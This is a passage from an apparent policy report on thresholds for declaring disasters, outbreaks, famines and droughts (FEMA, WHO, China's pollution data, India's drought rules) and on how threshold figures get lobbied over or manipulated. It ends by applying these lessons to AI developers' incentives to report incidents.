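Lobbying is easier to study in the case of the per capita indicator, FEMA's main trigger for aid to rebuild public facilities, because the rule is public and its history is well documented. A low figure benefits state and local governments by making more disasters eligible for federal money, while a higher one saves the federal government money. The Congressional Research Service (2012) concluded that changes such as a new per capita formula could reduce federal spending and shift some of the cost back to the states.

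According to the Government Accountability Office's *Disaster Assistance* (2001), the figure dates from 1986, when FEMA proposed that a state should be able to cover $1 of damage per resident. That was roughly 0.1 percent of state general fund spending. FEMA would have adjusted the figure each year according to how a state's personal income compared with the national average, so richer states would have had to absorb more damage before receiving help.

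State and local officials opposed the proposal, and Congress responded in the Stafford Act of 1988 by banning the refusal of aid solely because of a formula based on income or population, both of which FEMA's plan used. But FEMA kept using $1 per resident informally and left the figure unchanged for thirteen years, while inflation reduced its value.

By the 1990s some members of Congress wanted stricter criteria. In 1993 the House Appropriations Committee complained of a tendency to declare "more and more disasters", and its Senate counterpart later told FEMA to write specific rules. In 1998 FEMA suggested an indicator of $1.51, which would have made up for inflation since 1986. State emergency managers objected. FEMA's 1999 rule kept the figure at $1.00 and adjusted it only for future inflation. The Senate committee said the new indicators were "no more stringent than those used in the past."

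This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing the threshold. GAO states that FEMA used the lower figure in response to the state officials' comments. The concession has lasted because each year's inflation adjustment starts from the previous year's figure.

| Year | Actual indicator | With inflation counted from 1986 | Actual figure as a share of adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $1.00 | $1.51 (FEMA's 1998 proposal) | 66% |
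| 2012 | $1.35 | $2.07 | 65% |
| 2026 | $1.94 | $2.99 | 65% |

The 2012 figures come from GAO's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012), which called the indicator "artificially low." If it had risen with personal income rather than prices, it would have reached $3.57 in 2011. GAO examined 508 declarations from fiscal years 2004 to 2011 that included aid for public facilities. A quarter of them would not have met an indicator adjusted for inflation since 1986, and 44 percent would not have met one adjusted for income.

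Those disasters would not all have gone without aid, because FEMA can recommend a declaration on other grounds. FEMA (1999) cited that flexibility in defending the indicator, arguing that it did not breach the Stafford Act because it was never the sole factor. In practice, though, the indicator had become more important. FEMA's inspector general found that 40 percent of 192 declarations between 1988 and 1998 had fallen below $1 per resident. From 2008 to 2011, according to GAO, only 2 of 246 did. The two counts cover different sets of declarations, and in FEMA's broader count for 2005 to 2014, more declarations fell below the indicator. Still, as decisions followed the indicator more closely, states stood to lose more from an increase in it.

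GAO has also argued since 2001 that population is a poor guide to what a state can afford. It proposed using total taxable resources, a Treasury measure of the income a state could tax. With a national average of $1.00, Tennessee's indicator in 1998 would have been $0.88 and Washington State's $1.05, so the change would have helped poorer states and hurt richer ones. FEMA reviewed its guidelines but did not adopt the measure.

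The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) recommended that FEMA update the indicator. FEMA refused, replying that the existing figures clearly showed the severity of a disaster and that retroactive changes would affect current disasters. In *Congress Should Act on FEMA’s Refusal to Reform*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, then urged Congress to step in. The foundation calculated that an updated indicator would have prevented 50 to 78 of the 140 declarations in 2009 and 2010. That calculation assumes that every request below the new figure would have failed.

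### Attempts to raise it since 2016

In 2016 FEMA proposed a different approach, a "disaster deductible." A state would have covered a set amount of its rebuilding costs before federal aid began. The amount would have depended on the state's finances and disaster risk, and states could have earned credits for work to reduce future damage. The deductible would have applied to permanent repairs but not to emergency work such as clearing debris. FEMA took comments on a more detailed version until April 2017 but had not issued a final rule by that October.

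In December 2020, after Congress had ordered a review of its criteria, FEMA proposed a rule to correct the indicator for the years when it had not changed, and noted that the separate $1 million minimum had never been raised either (FEMA, 2020). The National Low Income Housing Coalition objected in *Proposed FEMA Rule Would Create Roadblocks for Presidential Disaster Declarations* (2020) that many states would have to suffer substantially more damage to get help. This proposal did not take effect either.

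According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026), FEMA has repeatedly suspended such proposals after significant criticism. Lobbying may explain this, but so may changes of administration, since new administrations often drop their predecessors' unfinished rules. Comments on the deductible closed three months after Trump succeeded Obama, and FEMA proposed the 2020 rule five weeks before Biden succeeded Trump. The evidence that lobbying changed the outcome is therefore weaker here than in 1999, when GAO recorded both the objection and FEMA's response.

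The latest attempt began in January 2025, when Trump created the FEMA Review Council to examine the agency. Some members wanted to cut aid for smaller disasters, while the council's co-chair, Kristi Noem, repeated the president's calls to eliminate FEMA in its existing form. In September 2025, a House committee separately approved the FEMA Act of 2025, a bill that would overhaul disaster relief. As of May 2026, the Senate had no companion bill.

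The council's final report, approved on May 7, 2026, recommended tighter criteria for declarations, including an indicator that made up for inflation between 1986 and 1999, the same correction FEMA suggested in 1998. According to the council's figures, reported in the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*, the indicator would rise from $1.94 to $2.99, and 29 percent of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would have fallen below it. That is about 16 declarations and $113 million in federal spending a year. The council also wanted states to spend a minimum amount each year before they could request a declaration, according to Smart Cities Dive.

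The council's figures imply that the average declaration at stake was worth about $7 million. These are mostly small disasters, for which federal aid matters more to a county than to the national budget. According to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026), supporters said that a higher threshold would reserve federal help for catastrophic events and encourage states to take more responsibility. The league, which represents local governments, warned that smaller and rural communities could find it harder to qualify.

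The effect would vary by state. Illinois estimated its August 2026 storm damage at $27.6 million, slightly above the existing indicator but well below the roughly $38.3 million it would have needed to reach the proposed figure. Delaware's winter storm damage, at $4.08 per resident, would still have qualified easily.

The president can change the criteria without Congress, though many of the council's other proposals would probably need legislation. PBS News reported that the White House did not immediately say whether Trump endorsed the recommendations. FEMA's next annual adjustment, on October 1, 2026, raised the indicator only to $2.01, an ordinary inflation increase. By then Trump had refused several requests that exceeded the existing figure. His discretion let him apply a stricter standard without proposing a rule, so states had no formal chance to object beforehand.

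## Why do some emergencies go undeclared?

Some emergencies go undeclared because reporting them would harm whoever has to do it. A governor who asks for disaster aid has little to lose, but a government that reports a disease outbreak can lose trade and tourism within days. In the second case v, the gain from declaring, is negative, so the s + v model predicts under-declaration.

Suppose the threshold is still 10 and severities are spread evenly from 0 to 20, but v now runs only from −6 to 0. Nobody reports an event below the threshold. Three in ten of the events that meet it also go unreported, all with a severity between 10 and 16. The true share could be higher, because v is unrelated to severity in this version, while other countries have reason to react more harshly to a more dangerous disease. If v were always minus half the severity, a government would report nothing below 20, twice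 the threshold. But severe outbreaks are also harder to hide, which could lower the share.

The best evidence on this problem comes from infectious disease. Governments have had a duty to report certain outbreaks since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have studied how their reporting changed as the incentives to report changed.

### What governments must report

In November 2002, health authorities in Guangdong, in southern China, told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) report in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* that an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel in late February 2003 and infected at least 16 people on the same floor. By May the disease, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), had infected 7,000 people in 30 countries.

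China did not officially report the SARS outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, but no international rule had required it to. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *Global Public Health Security*. WHO's member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might become an international emergency.

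The current text appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other potentially serious events, officials use a "decision instrument", a flow chart built on four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
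2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event.

The list of four diseases is close to a rule-based trigger, since one case is enough to require a report. The decision instrument leaves much more to judgment. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the instrument and concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results. The 24-hour deadline is also less strict than it looks, because it runs from the assessment, not from the first case. The instrument's fourth question makes the risk of restrictions a ground for reporting, even though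 fear of restrictions is the main reason for keeping quiet.

WHO does not have to wait for a government to report a possible emergency. It can follow up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Amendments adopted in 2024 changed the wording of this provision from "may" to "should".

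WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. As with a US disaster declaration, no measurement determines whether an event qualifies. The Director-General consults the affected government and seeks nonbinding advice from an emergency committee, a group of outside experts whom the Director-General selects for the event. The affected government can nominate a committee member and present its views.

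After a declaration, WHO issues recommendations that countries are free to ignore. A country that imposes stricter travel or trade measures must explain them. WHO can ask it to reconsider but cannot make it lift them. A government that reports promptly therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the restrictions it fears.

### Why governments report late

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models how a government decides whether to report when it has imperfect evidence of an outbreak. The model is a signaling game, in which one side has private information and the other draws conclusions from the first side's actions. Reporting may bring medical assistance but will probably also bring trade sanctions. Silence may avoid the sanctions but makes a large epidemic more likely.

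A much simpler version shows the main trade-off. Let B be the benefit of reporting, including outside help and the infections it prevents. Let L be the trade lost after a report, and F the trade lost anyway if the government stays silent but other countries suspect an outbreak. The government reports if

B > L − F.

Suppose B is 4 and L is 10. If nobody suspects anything, F is 0 and the government stays silent. If the government would lose 7 from suspicion alone, reporting adds a loss of only 3, which is less than B, so it reports. This is why Malani and Laxminarayan find that some sanctions encourage reporting. Penalties for a suspected but unreported outbreak make silence less attractive, although penalties that follow a report discourage reporting.

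They also find that better detection technology may not lead to more reporting. A more accurate test makes a report more convincing, which gives trading partners more reason to act on it and raises L. Informal surveillance, such as news reports of an outbreak, is less likely to discourage disclosure because it doesn't depend on what the government chooses to reveal.

The same incentives affect how hard a government looks for disease. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* explains that the more a country gains from reporting an outbreak, the more it gains from detecting one. A country that expects only punishment has less reason to pay for surveillance, so an outbreak may go unreported because the country never detected it, not because it concealed it.

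These ideas can be tested against reports of meningitis in Africa. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. Vaccination requirements for the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, began in 1988 and weakened countries' incentive to report outbreaks. By 1996, a new mechanism was providing vaccine to countries with outbreaks, which strengthened their incentive to report.

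Reporting fell after the first change, especially among countries that had reported relatively few cases between 1966 and 1979. After the second, it rose among countries that had not previously reported outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues conclude that countries may respond to incentives when they can, which suggests that small outbreaks are the most likely to go unreported. The evidence is indirect, because the number of countries reporting meningitis also depends on how much meningitis there is. Africa's largest recorded meningitis epidemic began in 1996 and may explain part of the later rise.

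Late reports can also be unintentional, because some governments lack the laboratories and staff to recognize an outbreak quickly. *Concealing Disease* (Worsnop, 2019) examined both this explanation and concealment, using data on how promptly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. Policy has concentrated on improving surveillance, but the study found evidence that unwillingness to report also contributes to the delays, so better laboratories alone would not eliminate them.

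### How consistently WHO declares emergencies

WHO has mixed incentives because a declaration can bring money and attention to an outbreak but can also lead to restrictions on the country whose cooperation WHO needs. The sign of v is therefore harder to predict for WHO than for the affected government.

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed all 66 statements that emergency committees had issued on nine events. Six of the nine events led to a declaration.

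| Event | Statements | Declared | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 9 | April 2009 | About a month after detection of the first cases |
| MERS, a coronavirus | 10 | No | First meeting about ten months after the first notification |
| Polio | 22 | May 2014 | After the committee's first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 9 | August 2014 | More than four months after WHO's notice of the outbreak |
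| Zika | 5 | February 2016 | Two months after a regional alert |
| Yellow fever | 2 | No | First meeting about four months after notification |
| Ebola, Congo (ninth outbreak) | 1 | No | Only one meeting |
| Ebola, Congo (tenth outbreak) | 6 | July 2019 | More than 11 months after the outbreak began |
| COVID-19 | 2 | January 2020 | A week after the committee's first meeting |

The committees applied the three criteria inconsistently. The Zika committee's statement recommended a declaration without mentioning a risk of international spread or a need for a coordinated response, although 25 countries in the Americas had reported cases. The yellow fever committee described a risk of spread and a need for more international support, yet advised against a declaration. Committees cited gaps in knowledge as a reason to call H1N1 and Zika extraordinary, but never called MERS extraordinary, although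 the virus was new and poorly understood.

The tenth Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how the expected consequences of a declaration can enter the decision. On June 14, 2019, the committee called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that it had spread to Uganda and asked other countries for more money, but said the event did not meet all three criteria. The committee had also debated how a declaration might affect the response and its "possible unintended consequences". In doing so, it weighed v along with s. That may be sensible if border closures would slow the delivery of aid, but the definition of an emergency includes no such test. The Regulations do tell the Director-General to consider interference with international traffic. WHO declared the emergency on July 17.

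Mullen and colleagues studied only the written statements, so the committees may have reasoned more consistently than they wrote. Vague criteria alone could also produce inconsistency, so it doesn't prove political influence, though vague criteria do make such influence hard to detect.

WHO's decision on the West African Ebola outbreak is one of the two most criticized for delay. WHO published its first notice of the outbreak on March 23, 2014. The emergency committee first met on August 6 and 7, after Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases, and WHO declared an emergency on August 8. The epidemic infected about 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. Nobody can say how many lives an earlier declaration would have saved, but several international commissions strongly criticized the delay.

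WHO's COVID-19 emergency committee, which had 15 members (Jee, 2020, *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*), first met on January 22, 2020, and found that it had too little information from China to reach a decision. The next day its members were almost evenly divided, and the committee said it was too early to declare an emergency. WHO declared one on January 30. The first meeting shows how incomplete information at an early step can leave an emergency undeclared later, even if the people making the final decision have nothing to gain from silence.

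### Did WHO over-declare in 2009?

WHO has also been accused of overreacting. The Director-General declared the first emergency under the new Regulations on April 25, 2009, over H1N1 influenza, as *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* recounts. On June 11 WHO declared the outbreak a pandemic, and some governments' advance vaccine contracts took effect. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and several governments had large amounts of vaccine left over.

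In June 2010 the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had done paid work for makers of influenza drugs and vaccines. WHO had not publicly disclosed those ties and had kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret. Critics suspected that industry had influenced the pandemic declaration and pointed out that WHO had recently removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths" from a description of pandemics on its website.

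In May 2011, an independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing and that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticized WHO for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret and for how it handled conflicts of interest. It also found that WHO had lacked a consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity.

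The dispute over declaring H1N1 an emergency arose partly because many critics judged it by severity. The legal definition of an international emergency sets no minimum number of deaths, so a mild disease that spreads quickly can qualify. The emergency committee said in April 2009 that H1N1 met all three criteria, which makes the charge of over-declaration weak under that definition.

Margaret Chan was Director-General of WHO during both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak. The criticism over influenza may have made WHO slower to declare an emergency over Ebola, but two decisions are too few to show that it did.

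### The "pandemic emergency" tier

After the COVID-19 decision, WHO's Director-General called for intermediate levels of alert, because having only two options, a full emergency or nothing, made decisions harder. According to Berman (2024), the later amendments to the International Health Regulations began in January 2022, when WHO's Executive Board urged countries to consider changes in response to weaknesses the pandemic had exposed. Member states adopted the amendments on June 1, 2024, and they took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025.

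The amendments created a new category, "pandemic emergency", but placed it above the existing one. An international emergency qualifies if it comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds those countries' health capacity, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
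- It requires rapid, coordinated international action involving all parts of government and society.

A higher tier lets WHO distinguish a regional emergency from a global one, but gives it no new option for an event near the lower threshold. The committee that met in January 2020 would still have had to choose between declaring an emergency and declaring nothing.

WHO first considered using the new tier, the pandemic emergency, for an Ebola outbreak in 2026. *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (WHO, 2026) records that on May 17 the Director-General declared an international emergency over cases in Congo and Uganda but found that they did not amount to a pandemic emergency. Congo had reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases. According to WHO (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared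 an emergency before convening a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with both decisions.

In its announcement, WHO also addressed the incentives to stay silent. It thanked the two governments for their "frankness" and told other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade.

The prompt declaration did not contain the epidemic. The virus had been circulating undetected in an area with armed conflict, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed. By November 17 Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO extended the emergency the next day. The harmful delay appears to have come from weak detection rather than from concealment or a slow decision by WHO.

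In the same month that WHO declared an emergency over Ebola, it chose not to declare one over a hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship MV Hondius, which had caused 11 cases and three deaths by May 13. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the early death rates were similar, at 27 percent for hantavirus and 33 percent for Ebola. It attributes the different decisions mainly to Ebola's greater capacity to spread between people, but adds that political and economic concerns also shape such decisions and that images of past Ebola epidemics carry emotional weight. The paper compares only two outbreaks, so it can't show how much those other influences mattered.

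### Governors, governments and AI developers

An AI developer that must report its own failure is more like a government with an outbreak to report than a governor seeking disaster aid.

| | Governor after a flood | Government with an outbreak | AI developer after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the first evidence | State and local officials | The government | The developer |
| What reporting can bring | Federal money | Medical help, lost trade and travel | Scrutiny, lawsuits, lost customers |
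| Likely sign of v | Positive | Often negative | Usually negative |
| Likely error | Over-declaration | Under-declaration | Under-declaration |

The developer has private evidence and bears most of the downside of reporting it, while much of the benefit goes to others, such as rival companies that can guard against the same failure. Resources makes a similar comparison with a hospital deciding whether to report its own medical errors. The developer may also be tempted not to look for incidents, since it will find few to report if it keeps poor records of what its AI agents do. If it does find one, it can draw out the assessment or describe the event in milder terms, much as a government can understate its case count.

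In some ways a developer has even less reason to report than a government does. A government that reports an outbreak can receive vaccines or medical teams, while a developer may get no help at all. If an outbreak grows, the government's own citizens fall ill, whereas much of the harm from an AI failure may fall on people outside the company. Outbreaks also tend to become visible as patients reach hospitals and travelers carry the disease abroad, but a near miss on a company's internal computers may leave no sign that outsiders can find. In the simplified reporting model, F would then be close to zero because nobody would suspect anything.

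Other differences favor reporting. Legislatures can impose fines on companies that stay silent, which WHO can't do to governments, and inspectors can demand a company's records. Lawmakers can also reduce the risk of coming forward with a safe harbour, which protects those who report promptly and in good faith. A developer may also expect the news to get out anyway, through an employee, a customer or a victim.

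These incentives probably make developers most willing to report failures that outsiders have already noticed or are likely to notice, and least willing to report near misses that only their own staff have seen.

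## Do numerical thresholds keep politics out?

Numerical thresholds can limit favoritism in the decision itself, but they give people a reason to manipulate the numbers. In the s + v model, a rule-based trigger removes v from the decision, so anyone who wants to influence the outcome has to change the measured severity s or the threshold t.

Much of the evidence comes from China, where officials' careers have depended on figures that the officials reported themselves.

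### How researchers detect bunching

Suppose an official must report a figure and is penalized if it exceeds 10. The official gives the penalty a weight of 3 and each unit of understatement a weight of 1, because bigger lies are harder to sustain. The official will report a true value of 12 as 10, but will report a value of 14 honestly. If many officials face the same choice, their reports will show bunching, a suspiciously large number of values just on the side of the threshold that avoids the penalty.

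Researchers detect it by sorting the reported values into narrow bands and using the bands farther from the threshold to estimate how many values should fall near it. The table shows invented figures for an air-quality index on which 100 or less counts as a clean day.

| Reported index | Days expected from the trend | Days reported |
|---|---|---|
| 86–90 | 52 | 52 |
| 91–95 | 50 | 50 |
| 96–100 | 48 | 71 |
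| 101–105 | 46 | 23 |
| 106–110 | 44 | 44 |
| 111–115 | 42 | 42 |

There were 23 extra days just below the line and 23 missing just above it, which suggests that someone moved days across. If each of the 94 days in the two middle bands had been equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 71 landing on the clean side would be about one in a million. The true chance is higher because bad air often lasts for several days.

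The test can't identify which 23 days had false reports. It can also raise false alarms, because people tend to round to numbers such as 100. And it misses false reports far from the threshold. For example, if officials entered every 250 as 180, the reports wouldn't pile up at 100.

### China's ceilings for accidental deaths

In 2004 China began giving each province annual ceilings for several categories of accidental deaths. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared provinces' reported deaths with the ceilings. They found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, which they interpreted as a sign of manipulation.

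The sharp break at the ceiling is stronger evidence of manipulated reporting than a fall in reported deaths, because the program was meant to save lives and may have done so. Real safety gains should lower the whole range of totals but leave it smooth around a ceiling of, say, 500, since chance still affects whether a province ends the year with 498 deaths or 503. Officials who choose which deaths to report can stop exactly at the ceiling. A late crackdown on dangerous mines might really keep some provinces just under it, but could not control the total precisely enough to explain a sharp break.

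Fisman and Wang also found that deaths fell further in provinces that gave city officials their own safety incentives. The incentives could have led officials to work harder to prevent accidents, given more people a reason to hide them, or both. Provinces also had a reason to overstate deaths, since a higher count could raise the next year's ceiling, but Fisman and Wang found no evidence that they did.

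Basing promotions on self-reported figures can also reward the wrong people. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied how Chinese mayors enforced the One Child Policy. The results mayors reported predicted who won promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The findings fit a model in which the government wanted to promote able officials but underestimated how hard their reports were to verify.

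### Blue-sky days

China's air-quality figures had a similar problem. From 2000 the government published a daily pollution index for major cities and used it to evaluate local officials. A "blue sky day" meant an index of 100 or less. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, from 2003 a city needed at least 80 percent blue-sky days in a year, among other criteria, to qualify for a national environmental award. The government raised the requirement to 85 percent in 2007.

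This created a daily and a yearly threshold. To reach 80 percent, a city needed 292 blue-sky days a year. A city with 285 could reach the target by lowering its reported index by a few points on seven slightly polluted days. The same study found a significant break in the reported index in official data from 37 large cities for 2000 to 2009.

In a 2013 draft of *Effortless Perfection*, a paper published the following year, Ghanem and Zhang tested cities' daily figures from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half the cities had reported suspicious levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across) around the blue-sky cutoff. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect. Rounding or faulty equipment would not obviously produce that pattern, so it strengthens the case for deliberate manipulation.

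Most blue-sky days were probably still genuine. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of the blue-sky days it reported each year. At 292 reported days a year, that would be between 12 and 49 days, enough to determine whether a city near the annual cutoff qualified.

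China later automated its monitoring, with cities switching on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings just before and after each switch. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. Real pollution would not jump on the day a city switched systems, so if the automatic readings were right, the earlier ones had been about a quarter too low.

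Lowering the figures by a few points on days just above 100 could not create so large a gap. The old figures were probably too low on many other days, where a bunching test would not have detected the problem. Differences in equipment may also explain part of the rise. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased after automation, which suggests that the false figures had left residents less protected.

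### Famine thresholds and missing data

A government can also keep a number from reaching a threshold by preventing anyone from collecting it. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, aid groups and governments use to grade hunger, has three main thresholds for famine:

- At least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight and height.
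- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Checking these thresholds requires people who can interview families, measure children and count deaths, often in a war zone. A famine finding may embarrass the authorities who control the area. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Sudan's government had suspended its participation in the IPC, just before a new report on the country. The IPC's Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts, nevertheless found famine in five areas of Sudan. A government that stops cooperating can still make later findings harder to support.

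Missing data can prevent a famine classification even where conditions are severe. In August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate but left neighboring North Gaza unclassified for lack of data, although it thought conditions there were as bad or worse. The committee also lacked full records of deaths in Gaza Governorate, but IPC rules allow analysts to infer that an area has passed one threshold if they have clear evidence on the other two. This rule makes it harder to block a finding by withholding data, but it requires analysts to rely on judgment as well as numbers.

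Israel, which controls entry to Gaza, rejected the finding and accused the IPC of halving its threshold for child malnutrition to 15 percent. The IPC replied that it had not changed its rules, and that 15 percent was its established threshold for malnutrition measured by arm circumference, which analysts can use when they lack weight and height data. The published threshold did not prevent a political dispute, but outsiders could check the accusation against the IPC's earlier manuals.

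### How Indian states chose their drought figures

India's drought rules included many numerical criteria, but state governments could choose among them or ignore them. The 2009 national drought manual, which the national government treated only as guidance, recommended four measures: rainfall, the area sown with crops, a satellite index of vegetation and an index of soil moisture. A state could consider declaring a drought if, for example, it received less than 75 percent of its average rainfall over the rainy season and vegetation and soil moisture were also poor.

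After poor rains in 2015, the campaign group Swaraj Abhiyan asked India's Supreme Court to order Bihar, Gujarat and Haryana to declare droughts. In the court's 2016 judgment, *Swaraj Abhiyan*, Justice Madan B. Lokur described how each state had relied on figures that made the problem look smaller.

Bihar cited statewide rainfall, which was 20 percent below average at the end of August. But by the end of September, 19 of its 38 districts had received less than 75 percent of their average rainfall, and the state gave the court only rainfall figures for the period after August. Haryana cited a rainfall shortfall of 16.4 percent for the calendar year, while the shortfall for the rainy season was 28.8 percent. Gujarat used a traditional estimate of crop yields that took months to complete. The manual recommended declaring drought in October, but Gujarat declared it in 526 villages on April 1,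 2016, and later added 468 more.

The states picked the area, period or indicator that suited them, and none of these choices required a false measurement. Not every refusal was clearly wrong. Haryana argued that irrigation covered 83 percent of the state and that grain production had risen, so the harm may have been smaller than the low rainfall suggested. Lokur accepted that grain production seemed adequate but objected that the state had ignored the vegetation and soil-moisture indexes.

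The economist Lisa Tarquinio studied whether elections affected drought declarations in three southern states, Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Karnataka. An early version, Tarquinio (2019), compared rainfall, election results and declarations from 2008 to 2018. Areas that met the rainfall cutoff were more likely to receive a declaration, so the formula had some of its intended effect. But *The Politics of Drought Relief* (Tarquinio, 2020) found that declarations were also more likely in areas with closer elections.

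Drought relief may itself change how close an election is, so simply comparing competitiveness with declarations could mislead. Tarquinio therefore predicted each area's competitiveness from a party's earlier local vote and the change in its support elsewhere in the state, since local relief should have little effect on either. The link between competition and declarations remained.

The evidence on party ties is less settled. The 2019 version found that areas represented by the state's ruling party were more likely to receive declarations, while the 2020 version found them less likely. The later result deserves more weight because its method is stronger, but the reversal calls for caution. Western University's *Lisa Tarquinio joins Department of Economics* (2021) reports that the research also found that relief often went to areas where no drought had occurred.

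Most of the years in the study came before India tightened its manual in 2016. The revised manual requires a measure of rainfall or dry spells and adds indicators of impact, such as soil moisture, according to a 2024 government answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. The government said that states had since followed the manual. But after Maharashtra declared drought in 42 subdistricts in October 2023, opposition parties still alleged that politics had influenced the selection, Frontline reported.

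An odd declaration isn't necessarily political. Karnataka declared drought in December 2018 in districts that had flooded that August. *Drought*, an audit of the state's preparations by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, attributed this to poor water conservation. It also found that 2,770 of Karnataka's 6,358 remote rain gauges were out of order by December 2023, and that the state had recorded 153 as stolen. With so many gauges broken or missing, officials could misjudge a drought.

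### Moving the decision, the measurement or the line

These cases show three ways to change the outcome under a numerical threshold. They leave different evidence behind.

| What changes | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Southern Indian states favored areas with close elections | Whether similar measurements led to similar decisions |
| The measurement | Chinese cities understated pollution | Whether values bunch at the line or differ from independent readings |
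| The line | A regulator raises or lowers the required level | Whether the published rule changed, and who benefited |

A binding rule blocks only the first of these. India's 2016 reform tightened the criteria for declaring a drought, which also affected who could get national money. N. Reddeppa, a member from Andhra Pradesh, complained in parliament that moderate droughts had qualified for national relief funds until the revision. A state could then measure rainfall honestly, apply the rules correctly and still lose aid because the threshold had changed. Inflation can also change a threshold's real value without anyone changing the rule, as it did with FEMA's per capita indicator.

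The strongest argument for numerical thresholds is that they make manipulation easier to see. Researchers could find the break in China's air-quality data because the government had published both the cutoff and the daily figures. Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers* describes how even an outsider, the American environmental consultant Steven Q. Andrews, used published data from dozens of Chinese cities to show that readings tended to fall just under the cutoff. If an official had judged each day "clean" or "dirty" without a number, researchers would have had no cutoff to check for bunching.

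A numerical threshold helps outsiders check a decision even when it does not bind the decider. India's Supreme Court could compare Bihar's claims with rainfall in each district. Because FEMA had a published indicator, Frank could identify nine requests that Trump had denied despite qualifying damage. WHO's three criteria for an emergency include no number that outsiders could use in this way.

But exposing manipulated figures doesn't correct them. Beijing's government denied Andrews's earlier allegations about its pollution statistics and did little to disprove them. The large jump in reported pollution came when automatic monitors reduced local officials' control over the readings.

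### When the regulated company holds the data

An AI developer that measures its own incidents is in much the same position as a Chinese city before automation. A numerical threshold would narrow the argument over whether an event is serious enough to report, but the developer would still decide how to count. If the law required developers to report incidents above a certain financial loss, a developer could split one failure into several smaller incidents or include only the losses it had confirmed. A compute threshold has the same weakness if only the developer counts the operations.

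In the earlier example, if understating severity costs a company 1 per unit and avoiding a report is worth 3, the company hides events with severities between 10 and 13. If outsiders could see so little that the cost fell to 0.5, it would hide events between 10 and 16. With severities spread evenly from 0 to 20, the share of reportable events it hides would double from 30 to 60 percent.

Bunching would also be hard to detect, because few AI incidents are likely to fall near any particular threshold. If ten incidents fell near one, and each was equally likely to land on either side, eight or more would land on the convenient side about 5 percent of the time by chance. China's cities reported a figure every day for years, which gave researchers far more data.

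Missing data is probably a greater risk than false data, because falsifying a figure is illegal and may leave evidence, whereas a company that never collected the data has no figure to falsify. If so, reported incidents should rise abruptly when an outsider gains access to a company's logs, even if its systems have not become more dangerous.

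## How were the legal thresholds for AI incidents set?

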